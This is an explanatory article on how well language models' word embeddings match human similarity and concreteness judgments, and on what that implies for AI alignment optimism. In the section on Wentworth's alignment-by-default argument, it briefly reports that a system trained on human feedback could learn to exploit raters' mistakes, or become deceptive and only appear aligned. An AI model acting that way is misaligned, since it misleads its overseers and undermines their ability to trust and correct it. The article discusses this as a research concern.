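# Do language models agree with people less about abstract and evaluative words than about concrete nouns?

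## What does it mean for a model and people to agree about a word?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. As it learns, it forms an internal record of how each word is used. For some years, psychologists and computer scientists have compared these records with what people report about the same words. The two often match well for everyday things such as tools and animals, so some people hope that AI systems will also share human concepts such as harm and consent. Whether the match extends to those concepts depends partly on the words and partly on what researchers count as a match.

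### Concrete, abstract and evaluative words

A concrete word, such as "table", refers to something people can perceive with their senses. An abstract word, such as "justice" or "theory", refers to something nobody can perceive directly. An evaluative word, such as "fair", "cruel" or "dignity", expresses approval or disapproval. Many evaluative words are abstract, but the two properties are separate. "Theory", for example, is abstract but doesn't express approval or disapproval.

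Concreteness comes in degrees, and psychologists measure it with a concreteness rating, the average of many people's answers on a scale from very abstract to very concrete. Most work in English now relies on the norms (a table of average human ratings) that Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman published in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. In 2013 they paid over 4,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate words from 1 to 5. Their instructions based concreteness on how one would explain a word to somebody. You can explain "couch" by pointing at one and "jump" by jumping, so both are concrete. "Justice" is hard to demonstrate, so you have to explain it with other words. Brysbaert and colleagues gathered at least 25 ratings for the great majority of items and kept those that at least 85% of raters knew, which left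 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions. In *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2022) illustrate the two ends of the scale with "banana", which has the highest possible average, 5.0, and "glory", which has 1.45. "Equality" has 1.41 and "religion" 1.71.

The ratings have known faults. The instructions mentioned all five senses and bodily action, but raters went mostly by sight and touch. "Deafening" scored 1.41, as abstract as "equality", although people in a separate study gave it the top score for hearing. The ratings are least trustworthy in the middle of the scale. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* (Pollock, 2017) showed that for nearly every word there, the average does not reflect the judgments raters actually made. One reason, according to *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025),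 is that raters have different senses in mind. A "game" can be a physical activity or a piece of strategy, and the average describes neither. Comparing words from opposite ends of the scale is therefore safer than relying on small differences. A word can also be general without being abstract, as "animal" is more general than "fish" but one can see both.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A language model represents a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The simplest way to make an embedding is to count the words that occur near the word. In about 10 billion words of web text, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli found "water" within twenty words of "fish" 56,049 times, "small" 30,864 times and "chip" 19,407 times. Raw counts favour words that are common everywhere, so they compared each count O with the count E expected by chance, using the formula O × log(O/E). After this weighting,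 "chip" scores well above "small". The weighted counts for many thousands of context words together form the embedding of "fish". This method relies on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Present-day language models learn their embeddings during training instead of counting, and a single number in them is seldom easy to interpret, but researchers compare these embeddings in much the same way.

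The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v when one treats them as arrows in space:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose the only context words were "water", "eat" and "court", and the entries were (3, 4, 0) for "salmon", (4, 3, 0) for "trout" and (0, 0, 5) for "verdict". For "salmon" and "trout", the top line is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For "salmon" and "verdict", the cosine is 0. Because the formula divides by length, a rare word and a frequent one can have a cosine of 1 if they appear with the same context words in the same proportions.

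### Four measures of agreement

The most direct test uses pairs of words. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, had 500 people rate 999 pairs by moving a slider from 0 to 6, with about 50 raters per pair. They asked people to rate similarity, not association. "Cup" and "mug" are similar, as are "envy" and "jealousy", while "car" and "tyre" are only related. The distinction was necessary because in an older, widely used test, "coffee" and "cup" had scored as more similar than "car" and "train", and a model that learns from which words occur together tends to make the same error. To score a model, researchers compute the cosine for every pair and correlate the cosines with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Hill and colleagues included 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111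 adjective pairs, and spread each group over the whole range of concreteness, so researchers can score a model separately on each kind of word.

In an odd-one-out task, people or models see three items and pick the least similar. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* gave people this task with words for tastes, colours and emotions. Given "green", "blue" and "sour", most people would drop "sour". "Green", "envy" and "unripe" is a harder choice, since each word belongs to a different category and has some tie to the other two. A model's choice can be calculated from its embeddings, without prompting it. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* did this for pictures of objects by taking the dot product of the embeddings, which is the numerator of the cosine formula, for each of the three possible pairs. The item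 left out of the pair with the highest dot product is the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which model and person agree, and random guessing would score about a third.

Dimension ratings measure one named quality of a word at a time, rather than its overall similarity to other words. In *Clustering, hierarchical organization, and the topography of abstract and concrete nouns*, Troche, Crutch and Reilly (2014) asked people to score nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes how researchers do this with a language model: they adapt the instructions written for people, ask the model for a number in the same range and correlate its answers with the human norms.

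In property generation, people or models get a word and list what it brings to mind, without using a scale. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) put 21 language models through two such experiments that psychologists had earlier run on people. One asks for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns. A coder then sorts the answers into four categories: sensorimotor content, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. For "art", somebody might list a colourful painting, awe, a favourite concert and creativity. If the coder files the painting and the concert under sensorimotor content, awe under emotion and creativity under verbal association, the profile of "art" is 50% sensorimotor, 25% emotion, 0% social and 25% verbal association. Chlapanis and colleagues correlate people's and models' percentages across all the nouns,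 one category at a time, and average the four correlations. A model that produced the right amount of emotional content overall but attached it to the wrong words would score badly.

A model can agree with people on ratings but not on free descriptions. For example, it may place "grief" correctly on an emotion scale but not mention emotion when asked what grief brings to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues consider free description, or property generation, the richer method because it captures what comes up unprompted. Troche and colleagues are more doubtful about using it with abstract words, which lack the clear categories and properties that make a dog's features easy to list. On all four measures, the standard for a model is the human ceiling, which is how much separate groups of people agree with one another.

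### A worked example with four words

Researchers often want to compare a whole set of words at once. They can use a method that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed for brain research in *Representational similarity analysis*. They make a table of how far apart people judge every pair of words to be (a dissimilarity matrix), make a second table from the model, and correlate the two. Because the comparison uses only distances, they don't need to work out which number in an embedding corresponds to what in a person's head.

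The words "knife", "spoon", "cruelty" and "kindness" make six pairs. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and the model's distance between two words is one minus their cosine similarity. All the figures here are invented.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife, spoon | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| cruelty, kindness | 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
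| knife, cruelty | 6 | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 0 |
| spoon, kindness | 8 | 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 |
| knife, kindness | 9 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| spoon, cruelty | 10 | 6 | 0.85 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n pairs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum. With six pairs this gives 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because a step on a human scale may not equal a fixed step in a model's distances.

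A high correlation over a whole table can hide an important error. This imaginary model places cruelty closer to kindness than a knife is to a spoon, even though its correlation of 0.89 suggests close agreement with people. The mistake is plausible for a system trained on text, because opposites tend to occur in similar sentences. Anybody interested in values would care about it more than about the other five pairs together.

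Real studies need more than four words. The toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 items, which make 190 pairs, for one of its significance tests. They also warn about tied values, because in their simulation, crude tables that did little more than sort items into categories got a higher Spearman correlation than the true table did. They recommend Kendall's tau-a for such cases.

### Kinds of word and kinds of dimension

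Words can be abstract or concrete, and the dimensions on which people rate them can be sensory or non-sensory. People can rate any word on any dimension, such as how strongly "banana" relates to morality or "justice" to smell. Troche and colleagues had people rate 200 abstract and 200 concrete nouns on the same twelve dimensions, including sensation, action, emotion, morality and quantity.

The two contrasts overlap, so they are easy to confuse. When Troche and colleagues reduced the twelve dimensions to three factors, concreteness correlated at 0.78 with the factor for perceptual salience and at −0.56 with the one for emotion and social life. The abstract nouns in their sample therefore tended to be less sensory and more emotional. But neither correlation is close to 1 or −1, so a result about dimensions does not translate directly into a result about words. For instance, *Does Conceptual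 Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that language models come close to people on emotion but fall short on sensory and motor qualities. We can't tell from this whether the same models do better on "justice" than on "hammer", since both words have an emotional side and a sensory side, however faint.

### Two opposed predictions

Researchers have long disputed where meaning comes from, and the answer affects what we should expect of a model trained only on text. Grounded cognition is the family of theories in which a word's meaning depends on its link to perception, action, feeling or social experience. Bolognesi explains that, on this view, understanding "kick" partly involves re-enacting the movement. Abstract words have always been harder for these theories to explain because they don't refer to physical things or movements. Bolognesi sets out several replies. Abstract words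 may draw on emotion and social life, they may borrow from the physical world through metaphor, as when people think of justice as a balance, or they may call up whole situations, with participants, actions and a setting. If that is right, a model without a body should miss bodily and emotional content in abstract words as well as concrete ones.

The opposing view goes back to the psychologist Allan Paivio. According to his dual coding theory, as Troche and colleagues summarise it, the meaning of concrete words has both a visual and a verbal basis, while the meaning of abstract words is almost entirely verbal. The rating instructions of Brysbaert and colleagues reflect the same idea by labelling the abstract end of the scale "language based". If people learn "justice" mainly from other words, then a model trained on more words than any person has read should do well on abstract words and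 worse on concrete ones such as "banana".

Few researchers now hold either position in its pure form. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a growing consensus that people learn concepts both by sensing and acting and from language alone. The two positions still make conflicting predictions, most sharply about words for feelings. Raters put "loving" at 1.73 and "sailing" at 4.17 on the concreteness scale, though Brysbaert and colleagues remark that many more people are likely to have experienced loving than sailing. The scale therefore places "loving" among the words that people know through language. A theorist who grounds abstract words in emotion would instead expect it to be among the hardest for a machine without feelings to learn. It may also be that people write about their feelings so often and so fully that text already contains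 much of what people learn about them through their bodies.

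## Why does agreement about concrete objects encourage optimism about AI alignment?

If text holds much of what people learn through their bodies, it may also hold much of what they care about. That possibility matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what "harm" or "fairness" covers in enough detail for a machine to follow. An optimist can reply that nobody needs to, because a capable model will have learned the concepts already. In full, the argument combines claims from several authors:

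1. Different learners that predict the world well arrive at the same high-level concepts.
2. Researchers can already observe this convergence, both among AI models and between models and people.
3. Human values, or the concepts needed to state them, are among the shared concepts.
4. A capable model will therefore contain them before anybody tries to teach them.
5. Alignment then becomes a matter of finding them in the model and pointing its behaviour at them.

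Premise 1 is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Studies of objects support premise 2 and, through it, premise 1. Premise 3 is a separate claim, and not everyone who accepts the first two accepts it.

### Trees and human values

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), covers all five steps in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts by imagining a computer simulation of every molecule in some people. The simulation would include everything about their values without showing anyone where to look. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest could predict anything the trees do, but nothing in it would correspond neatly to "tree". To count the trees, someone would first have to work out which molecules belonged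 to which tree. Predictive power is therefore not enough for premise 4 to be useful.

In some neural networks, researchers have found a single unit, or a simple combination of a few units, that becomes active in response to trees. Wentworth explains this by suggesting that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that still matters far away. The exact position of each cell in an oak makes no difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air in between obscures its effects. A system with limited capacity can't keep track of every molecule, so it keeps the summary, and networks with different designs and different data should keep roughly the same one.

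Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that values are part of the information in it, much as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". One might object that human values are unlikely to form a tidy concept because they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he answers that trees are a jumble too. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will represent human values in some simple, identifiable form. Part of his reason is the "remarkable track record" of crude systems in learning natural abstractions, so success with things like trees directly raises his estimate for values.

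Wentworth gives premise 5 much lower odds. Suppose engineers train a second system on human feedback and give it access to the first. Feedback is an imperfect measure of what people want, and a system that learned exactly how people produce it would also learn to exploit their mistakes. But if the first system already represents human values simply, the easiest way for the second to score well may be to use that representation. This works only if the feedback is accurate enough to favour real values but too noisy for the system to learn how people generate it. Wentworth concedes that no level of feedback quality may meet both conditions. He thinks the most likely failure is deception, where training shapes the system to only look right.

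He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the simple representation of values exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, which fits his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He suggests the long-term chance is perhaps half that. He therefore expected even this optimistic case to fail about nine times in ten. He also admits that nobody knows what kind of thing a representation of values would be, so researchers might not recognise one if they found it.

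Wentworth now makes a narrower claim about values. He endorses the view that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction. This leaves only the weaker form of premise 3, which is about the concepts needed to state values. For premise 5, *Convergence of abstractions* proposes building a fairly simple optimising system around a model that represents values accurately, and using that representation as the system's target. The essay describes this as far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

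### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defend a version of premises 1 and 2. They propose that neural networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the reality that casts them.

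Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. A bigger model is more likely to be able to express the best solution, if one exists. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that bigger networks favour them more strongly.

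They also work through an idealised case. Imagine a learner that sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the dot product of two embeddings settles at a constant plus the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, their PMI is log 5. PMI compares observed with expected counts, as log(O/E) does in the formula for weighting the words around "fish". Suppose that every event matches exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner that sees only pictures ends up with the same table of similarities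 as one that sees only sentences. Colour gives some support outside this idealised case. Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from images and from text, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

Huh and colleagues' main experiments measure whether models agree about which items are close together. For each item, they find its nearest neighbours in two models and compute the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks agreed more with one another about photographs of places. They then compared language models with vision models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that would be fewer than two in common on average. They leave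 open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

The hypothesis applies least well to the kind of concept that premise 3 needs. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. When two sources carry different information, Huh and colleagues expect models to agree only as far as the information overlaps. They say that abstract concepts need a more nuanced version of the hypothesis. They make no claim about human values. Their closest prediction is that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less, though the biases would remain.

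Later work has questioned both the evidence and its interpretation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Trained models scored 0.612 on a common measure of how similar two models' representations are, while untrained models, with random parameters, scored 0.864. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. The paper presents this as a limit on the hypothesis, not a refutation. It argues that models come to represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently.

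*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something inside a system becomes active for horses and also for cows on a dark night, we can't tell from correlation whether it stands for horses or for horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. The paper offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the structure of whatever generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts the trend but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

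Agreement among models does not guarantee agreement with people either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the missing assumption that human brains share the representation on which models converge. If they do, models that are larger, train on more tasks or handle both images and text should resemble brains more closely. The evidence most relevant to the optimistic argument compares models with people directly.

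### Object concepts in people and models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, ran the odd-one-out task with THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. They used 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made between photographs, and gave the same triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and short descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. For people and for each model, they gave every object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them near zero, and adjusted the lists to predict the choices as well as possible. They kept 66 numbers per object, one for each dimension. Most of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

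These dimensions correctly predicted 56.7% of new choices by ChatGPT-3.5, 63.4% by Gemini and 64.1% by people, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Du and colleagues tested each set of dimensions on choices from its own source, so these figures show that a short list of qualities explains much of how each model chooses, not that the models agree with people. To measure agreement, they compared the models' dimensions with the human ones and found that 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's 66 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is lenient, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Still, these matches appeared even though nobody had trained the models to sort objects as people do.

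People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked, and the models divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables or headwear. In one triplet, people could choose by redness, while ChatGPT-3.5 chose by whether things were protective. Gemini did better on shape but still had no dimension for red or black.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Using representational similarity analysis, they found that ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they used the dimensions to predict activity at each small point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's did 90% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's did nearly as well as the human ones. The match was especially clear in regions that respond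 to faces, bodies and places. Both models are now several generations old. The study tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 triplets and still found notable differences from people.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied the internal representations of models trained only to predict text. They mainly used LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it a reverse dictionary task. The model read example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to produce "moon". It produced the exact word for 79.5% of the THINGS descriptions when given one example, and for 89.4% when given 24. Xu and colleagues took the model's internal state after it had read each description as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words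 such as "bat".

They tested these representations against several kinds of human judgment:

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings in SimLex-999 | 0.776 | 0.464 for FastText, an older word-embedding model |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted correctly | 52.4% | 67.7% human ceiling, 43.5% for FastText |
| Objects placed in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% for FastText |
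| Median correlation with ratings of features, such as the speed of animals | 0.817 | 0.954 between two halves of the human raters |

Agreement is high for categories and for most features. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature, and it was weakest for the age of clothing. The model matched people less well on odd-one-out choices, where it covered a little over half the distance from chance to the human ceiling. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, and Du and colleagues found something similar with different models and a different method.

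Xu and colleagues also support the claim that models converge on one another. Among 66 other open models they tested, those whose concepts were arranged more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests (rank correlation 0.831). They explicitly connect this to the Platonic hypothesis and say it lays the groundwork for aligning AI with people through concepts. They note that a model does not necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text, which matters for premise 5. They leave a fuller study of abstract concepts to future work.

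### Whether a model's concepts hold together across tasks

An earlier study of objects, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), reached a less encouraging result. The researchers estimated how similar 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians were to one another in three ways: from lists of features, from choices about which of two words was closer to a third (triplets), and from direct ratings of pairs. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgments from Americans, years later, but the human results still agreed closely. Feature lists accounted for 96% of the variation in the distances estimated from triplets and 84% of the variation in those estimated from ratings. Triplets and ratings shared 72% of their variation.

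They then gave the same three tasks to GPT-3, which had been OpenAI's leading model a few years earlier. The table shows how much of the variation in each human estimate GPT-3's answers explained.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplet choices | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplet choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

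GPT-3 did well on the first two tasks and badly on the third. Its pair ratings also explained less than half the variation in its own feature lists and triplet choices. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people draw on a stable core of concepts whatever they do with a word, while a language model may not, because it builds each word's representation from the surrounding text. The results also fit the narrower conclusion that most of the incoherence came from the ratings, since GPT-3's feature lists and triplet choices shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least consistent pair of human tasks. Some models became more consistent when asked to reason step by step, but they remained less consistent than people.

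The finding is best read as describing GPT-3 and its contemporaries, although *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cited it as a general contrast between people and language models. LLaMA3-70B seems more consistent in one respect. When Xu and colleagues changed the examples that came before a description, the distances between concepts hardly changed, and the arrangement after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the one after 120. But they varied the examples within a single task, whereas Suresh and colleagues varied the task itself.

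Several of the same researchers later tested newer models on objects. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 open models on 128 objects and compared them with the human data from THINGS. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of agreement with people, while learning from images as well as text brought no clear benefit. Some open models agreed with people more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did despite scoring much lower on a standard reasoning test, so general ability was an imperfect guide to agreement. FastText also did well, which suggests that older word embeddings are enough to produce a fair amount of agreement about objects. Because the study used only one kind of task, it can't show whether newer models would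 pass the 2023 test of coherence.

Within their 128 objects, people and models agreed more about items that raters considered more concrete or more typical of their category, and less about words with several meanings. This comparison covers only things one can see, such as lions, banjos and cars. The other studies used similar material. Huh and colleagues used photographs of places and captioned images, Du and colleagues used everyday objects, and Suresh and colleagues used things such as crocodiles and chisels. Most of the stimuli behind premise 2 are names or pictures of physical things. The exceptions include the verbs and abstract nouns in SimLex-999 and the 213 emotion words on which Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis.

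## Do models match people's similarity judgments less well for abstract nouns and verbs?

Models trained on text match people's similarity ratings about as well for abstract words as for concrete ones. They have matched them less well for verbs, including verbs for visible actions. Models trained on pictures get much worse as words become more abstract. Most of this evidence comes from SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues' set of 999 rated word pairs, which includes verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns. Much of it concerns models that are now five to twelve years old.

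### How SimLex-999 tests abstract words

Hill and colleagues took 900 of their pairs from a database of free associations, in which people had seen a word and written down the first related word that came to mind. They made the other 99 pairs by joining words at random. Because the words in nine out of ten pairs have some association, a model can't score well just by detecting association. "Leave" and "enter" are among the 100 most strongly associated pairs in the set, but raters gave them only 1.38 out of 10 for similarity. "Attention" and "awareness" rank 895th for association and were rated 8.73 for similarity.

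To check that people could distinguish similarity from relatedness, Hill and colleagues asked 100 new raters to judge the pairs from an older test under the SimLex instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that earlier researchers had classed as similar, but at only 0.38 for pairs classed as merely related. All the models in the original study did worse on the 333 most strongly associated SimLex pairs than on the full SimLex set.

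Within each part of speech, half the SimLex pairs have a first word that scores above 4 on a concreteness scale from 1 to 7, and the rest have one that scores 4 or below. Each half includes some pairs whose words are similarly concrete and others whose words differ more in concreteness. These four groups were used only to select the pairs. Researchers who report results by concreteness usually rank all 999 pairs and divide them into quarters, from most abstract to most concrete.

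People agree with each other slightly more about the abstract pairs than about the concrete ones, so inconsistent human ratings would be an unlikely explanation if a model did worse on abstract pairs. People agree most about adjectives. Hill and colleagues suggest that many of the adjective pairs lie on a single scale, such as from freezing to hot, which makes them easier to judge consistently.

The models of 2014 showed no general weakness on abstract words. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings, while the average correlation between two raters was 0.67. Hill and colleagues compared three types of model by part of speech, and all three did best on adjectives, which are on average the most abstract of the three parts of speech. Word2vec, which learns embeddings by predicting nearby words, did better than the other two on every part of speech but worse than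 simpler counting methods on the most concrete quarter of word pairs.

### Text and pictures compared

*Language with vision* (Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer comparison of two very different kinds of embedding. GloVe, from 2014, learns from how often words occur together in text. PictureBook searches the web for images of a word and passes the top results through an image-recognition network, whose output becomes the embedding. The table gives correlations with people's SimLex ratings, multiplied by 100. The third column combines the two embeddings, and the last shows a version of GloVe that Shahmohammadi and colleagues adjusted using captioned photographs.

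| SimLex-999 pairs | GloVe (text) | PictureBook (images) | Both combined | GloVe adjusted with captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract quarter | 43.3 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 54.6 |
| Second quarter | 41.6 | 27.5 | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Third quarter | 42.3 | 46.2 | 50.4 | 48.1 |
| Most concrete quarter | 40.2 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Adjectives | 62.2 | 11.7 | 46.2 | 73.8 |
| Nouns | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
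| Verbs | 19.6 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 34.6 |

GloVe's scores hardly change with concreteness. They are 3 points higher at the abstract end, but with about 250 pairs in each quarter, chance alone could move each score by about 10 points in either direction. PictureBook, whose embeddings are made from images, falls from 60.7 at the concrete end to 14.4 at the abstract end, too large a drop to be due to chance. Both kinds of embeddings are weak on verbs in this comparison.

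The flat line for GloVe is weaker evidence about abstract nouns in particular, because the quarters mix parts of speech. Adjectives and verbs are on average more abstract than nouns, so the abstract quarters probably contain more of both. Adjectives would raise GloVe's score there and verbs would lower it, so the total could hide a drop or a rise among nouns. Settling this would require scores for the 666 noun pairs split by concreteness, which the published table does not give.

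### Why images help with some words and harm others

An image search for "banana" returns similar pictures, which show what bananas have in common with lemons. A search for "justice" might return courtrooms, statues and scales. An embedding made from those pictures records what courtrooms and scales look like, so it may place "justice" near "kitchen" and far from "fairness". Adding such an embedding to GloVe dilutes information that was already good. The combined version scores 17 points higher than GloVe on the most concrete quarter but nearly 7 points lower on the most abstract.

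Newer models that learned from text and images together showed a similar pattern. In *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández (2021) compared BERT, a text-only language model that Google released in 2018, with five models built on it that had also learned from pictures. They ran about 114,000 captions and short story fragments through each model, and gave most of the models the matching photograph too. They averaged each word's representations over all the sentences that contained it to get one embedding per word, which they scored with cosines in the usual way. They also scored the models on SimVerb-3500, a later set containing only verbs.

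| Word pairs | BERT (text only) | Five models trained with images |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, all pairs | 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| SimLex-999, both words concrete | 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| SimVerb-3500, all pairs | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.39 |
| SimVerb-3500, both verbs concrete | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.15 |

All five models did better than BERT on the concrete SimLex pairs but worse on the full set, so they must have done worse than BERT on the more abstract pairs. LXMERT, one of the five, scored highest on the concrete pairs and lowest on the full set.

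For example, people consider "creator" and "maker" almost synonymous, and BERT placed them in the top fifth of pairs for similarity. ViLBERT, another of the five, placed them in the second-lowest fifth. In the captions Pezzelle and colleagues used, "creator" tends to refer to a person and "maker" to a machine. ViLBERT had correctly learned that the two look different in photographs, but this is irrelevant to what the words mean in general. The pictures helped with "bakery" and "zebra", which people rate among the least similar pairs in another test. BERT gave this pair a middling similarity, and both ViLBERT and a model called Vokenization gave it a lower one.

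The review *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) also concluded that models trained on both images and text did not generally match human similarity judgments better than text-only models such as BERT. But it drew on the work of Pezzelle and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

Images don't always harm abstract words. The last column of the GloVe table shows gains of 11 points on the most abstract quarter and 19 on the most concrete. Shahmohammadi and colleagues achieved this by keeping GloVe's embeddings and adjusting them all in the same way. If t is a word's GloVe embedding, its new embedding is

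g = tM

where M is a single table of weights. To find M, they had a network read the adjusted embeddings of the words in a caption, one after another, and predict the numbers that an image-recognition network produced for the photograph. They trained it on about 118,000 photographs, each with five captions, using only the 10,000 most frequent caption words. They then applied the same M to two million words, including abstract ones that nobody had photographed. Because M is linear, it can stretch and rotate the whole space of words but can't move one word on its own. "Justice" therefore keeps most of what GloVe learned about it from text.

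Shahmohammadi and colleagues take the gain on abstract words as support for the theory that these words become linked to perception indirectly, through related concrete words. A more modest explanation is that the adjusted embeddings favour words with similar meanings, whereas GloVe also places words close together because they often occur together, such as "people" and "many" or "weird" and "sorta". This correction improves SimLex-999 scores for every kind of word, so the score would rise even if "justice" had gained no perceptual content. Similarity scores also don't show how visual training affects ratings of single qualities such as colour or smell.

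In the same study, Shahmohammadi and colleagues pooled six tests, kept the 8,936 pairs with concreteness ratings, and found that embeddings were generally more accurate for concrete words. But the most abstract pairs came mainly from SimVerb-3500, which tests verbs, while the most concrete came mainly from MEN, which uses words from image labels and had raters judge relatedness rather than similarity. GloVe scored 80.5 on MEN and 28.3 on SimVerb. We therefore can't tell from the pooled result how much of the gap comes from abstractness, how much from verbs and how much from the question that raters answered.

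### Why verbs were difficult

The 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999 are a small sample, and by 2016 the best system had reached a correlation of 0.73 on them, slightly above the average agreement between two raters. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) therefore built SimVerb-3500, a larger test with 3,500 pairs and 827 verbs. Most pairs again came from the free-association database. To cover the range of English verbs, the researchers added others from VerbNet, a dictionary that sorts verbs into classes such as motion and communication.

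At least ten people rated each pair, following the SimLex guidelines. "Reply" and "respond" scored 9.79 out of 10, "snore" and "snooze" 4.15, "walk" and "crawl" 2.32, and "stay" and "leave" 0.17. On the 170 pairs that also appear in SimLex-999, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91.

People agreed very well about verbs, with an average correlation of 0.84 between two raters and 0.86 between one rater and the average of the others. The best model trained only on text had a correlation of just 0.36 with the human ratings. Unlike in the earlier test, the gap was too wide for unreliable human ratings to explain. A system that also used a database of paraphrases and extra linguistic constraints reached 0.63, so these sources contained information that would have helped the text-only models.

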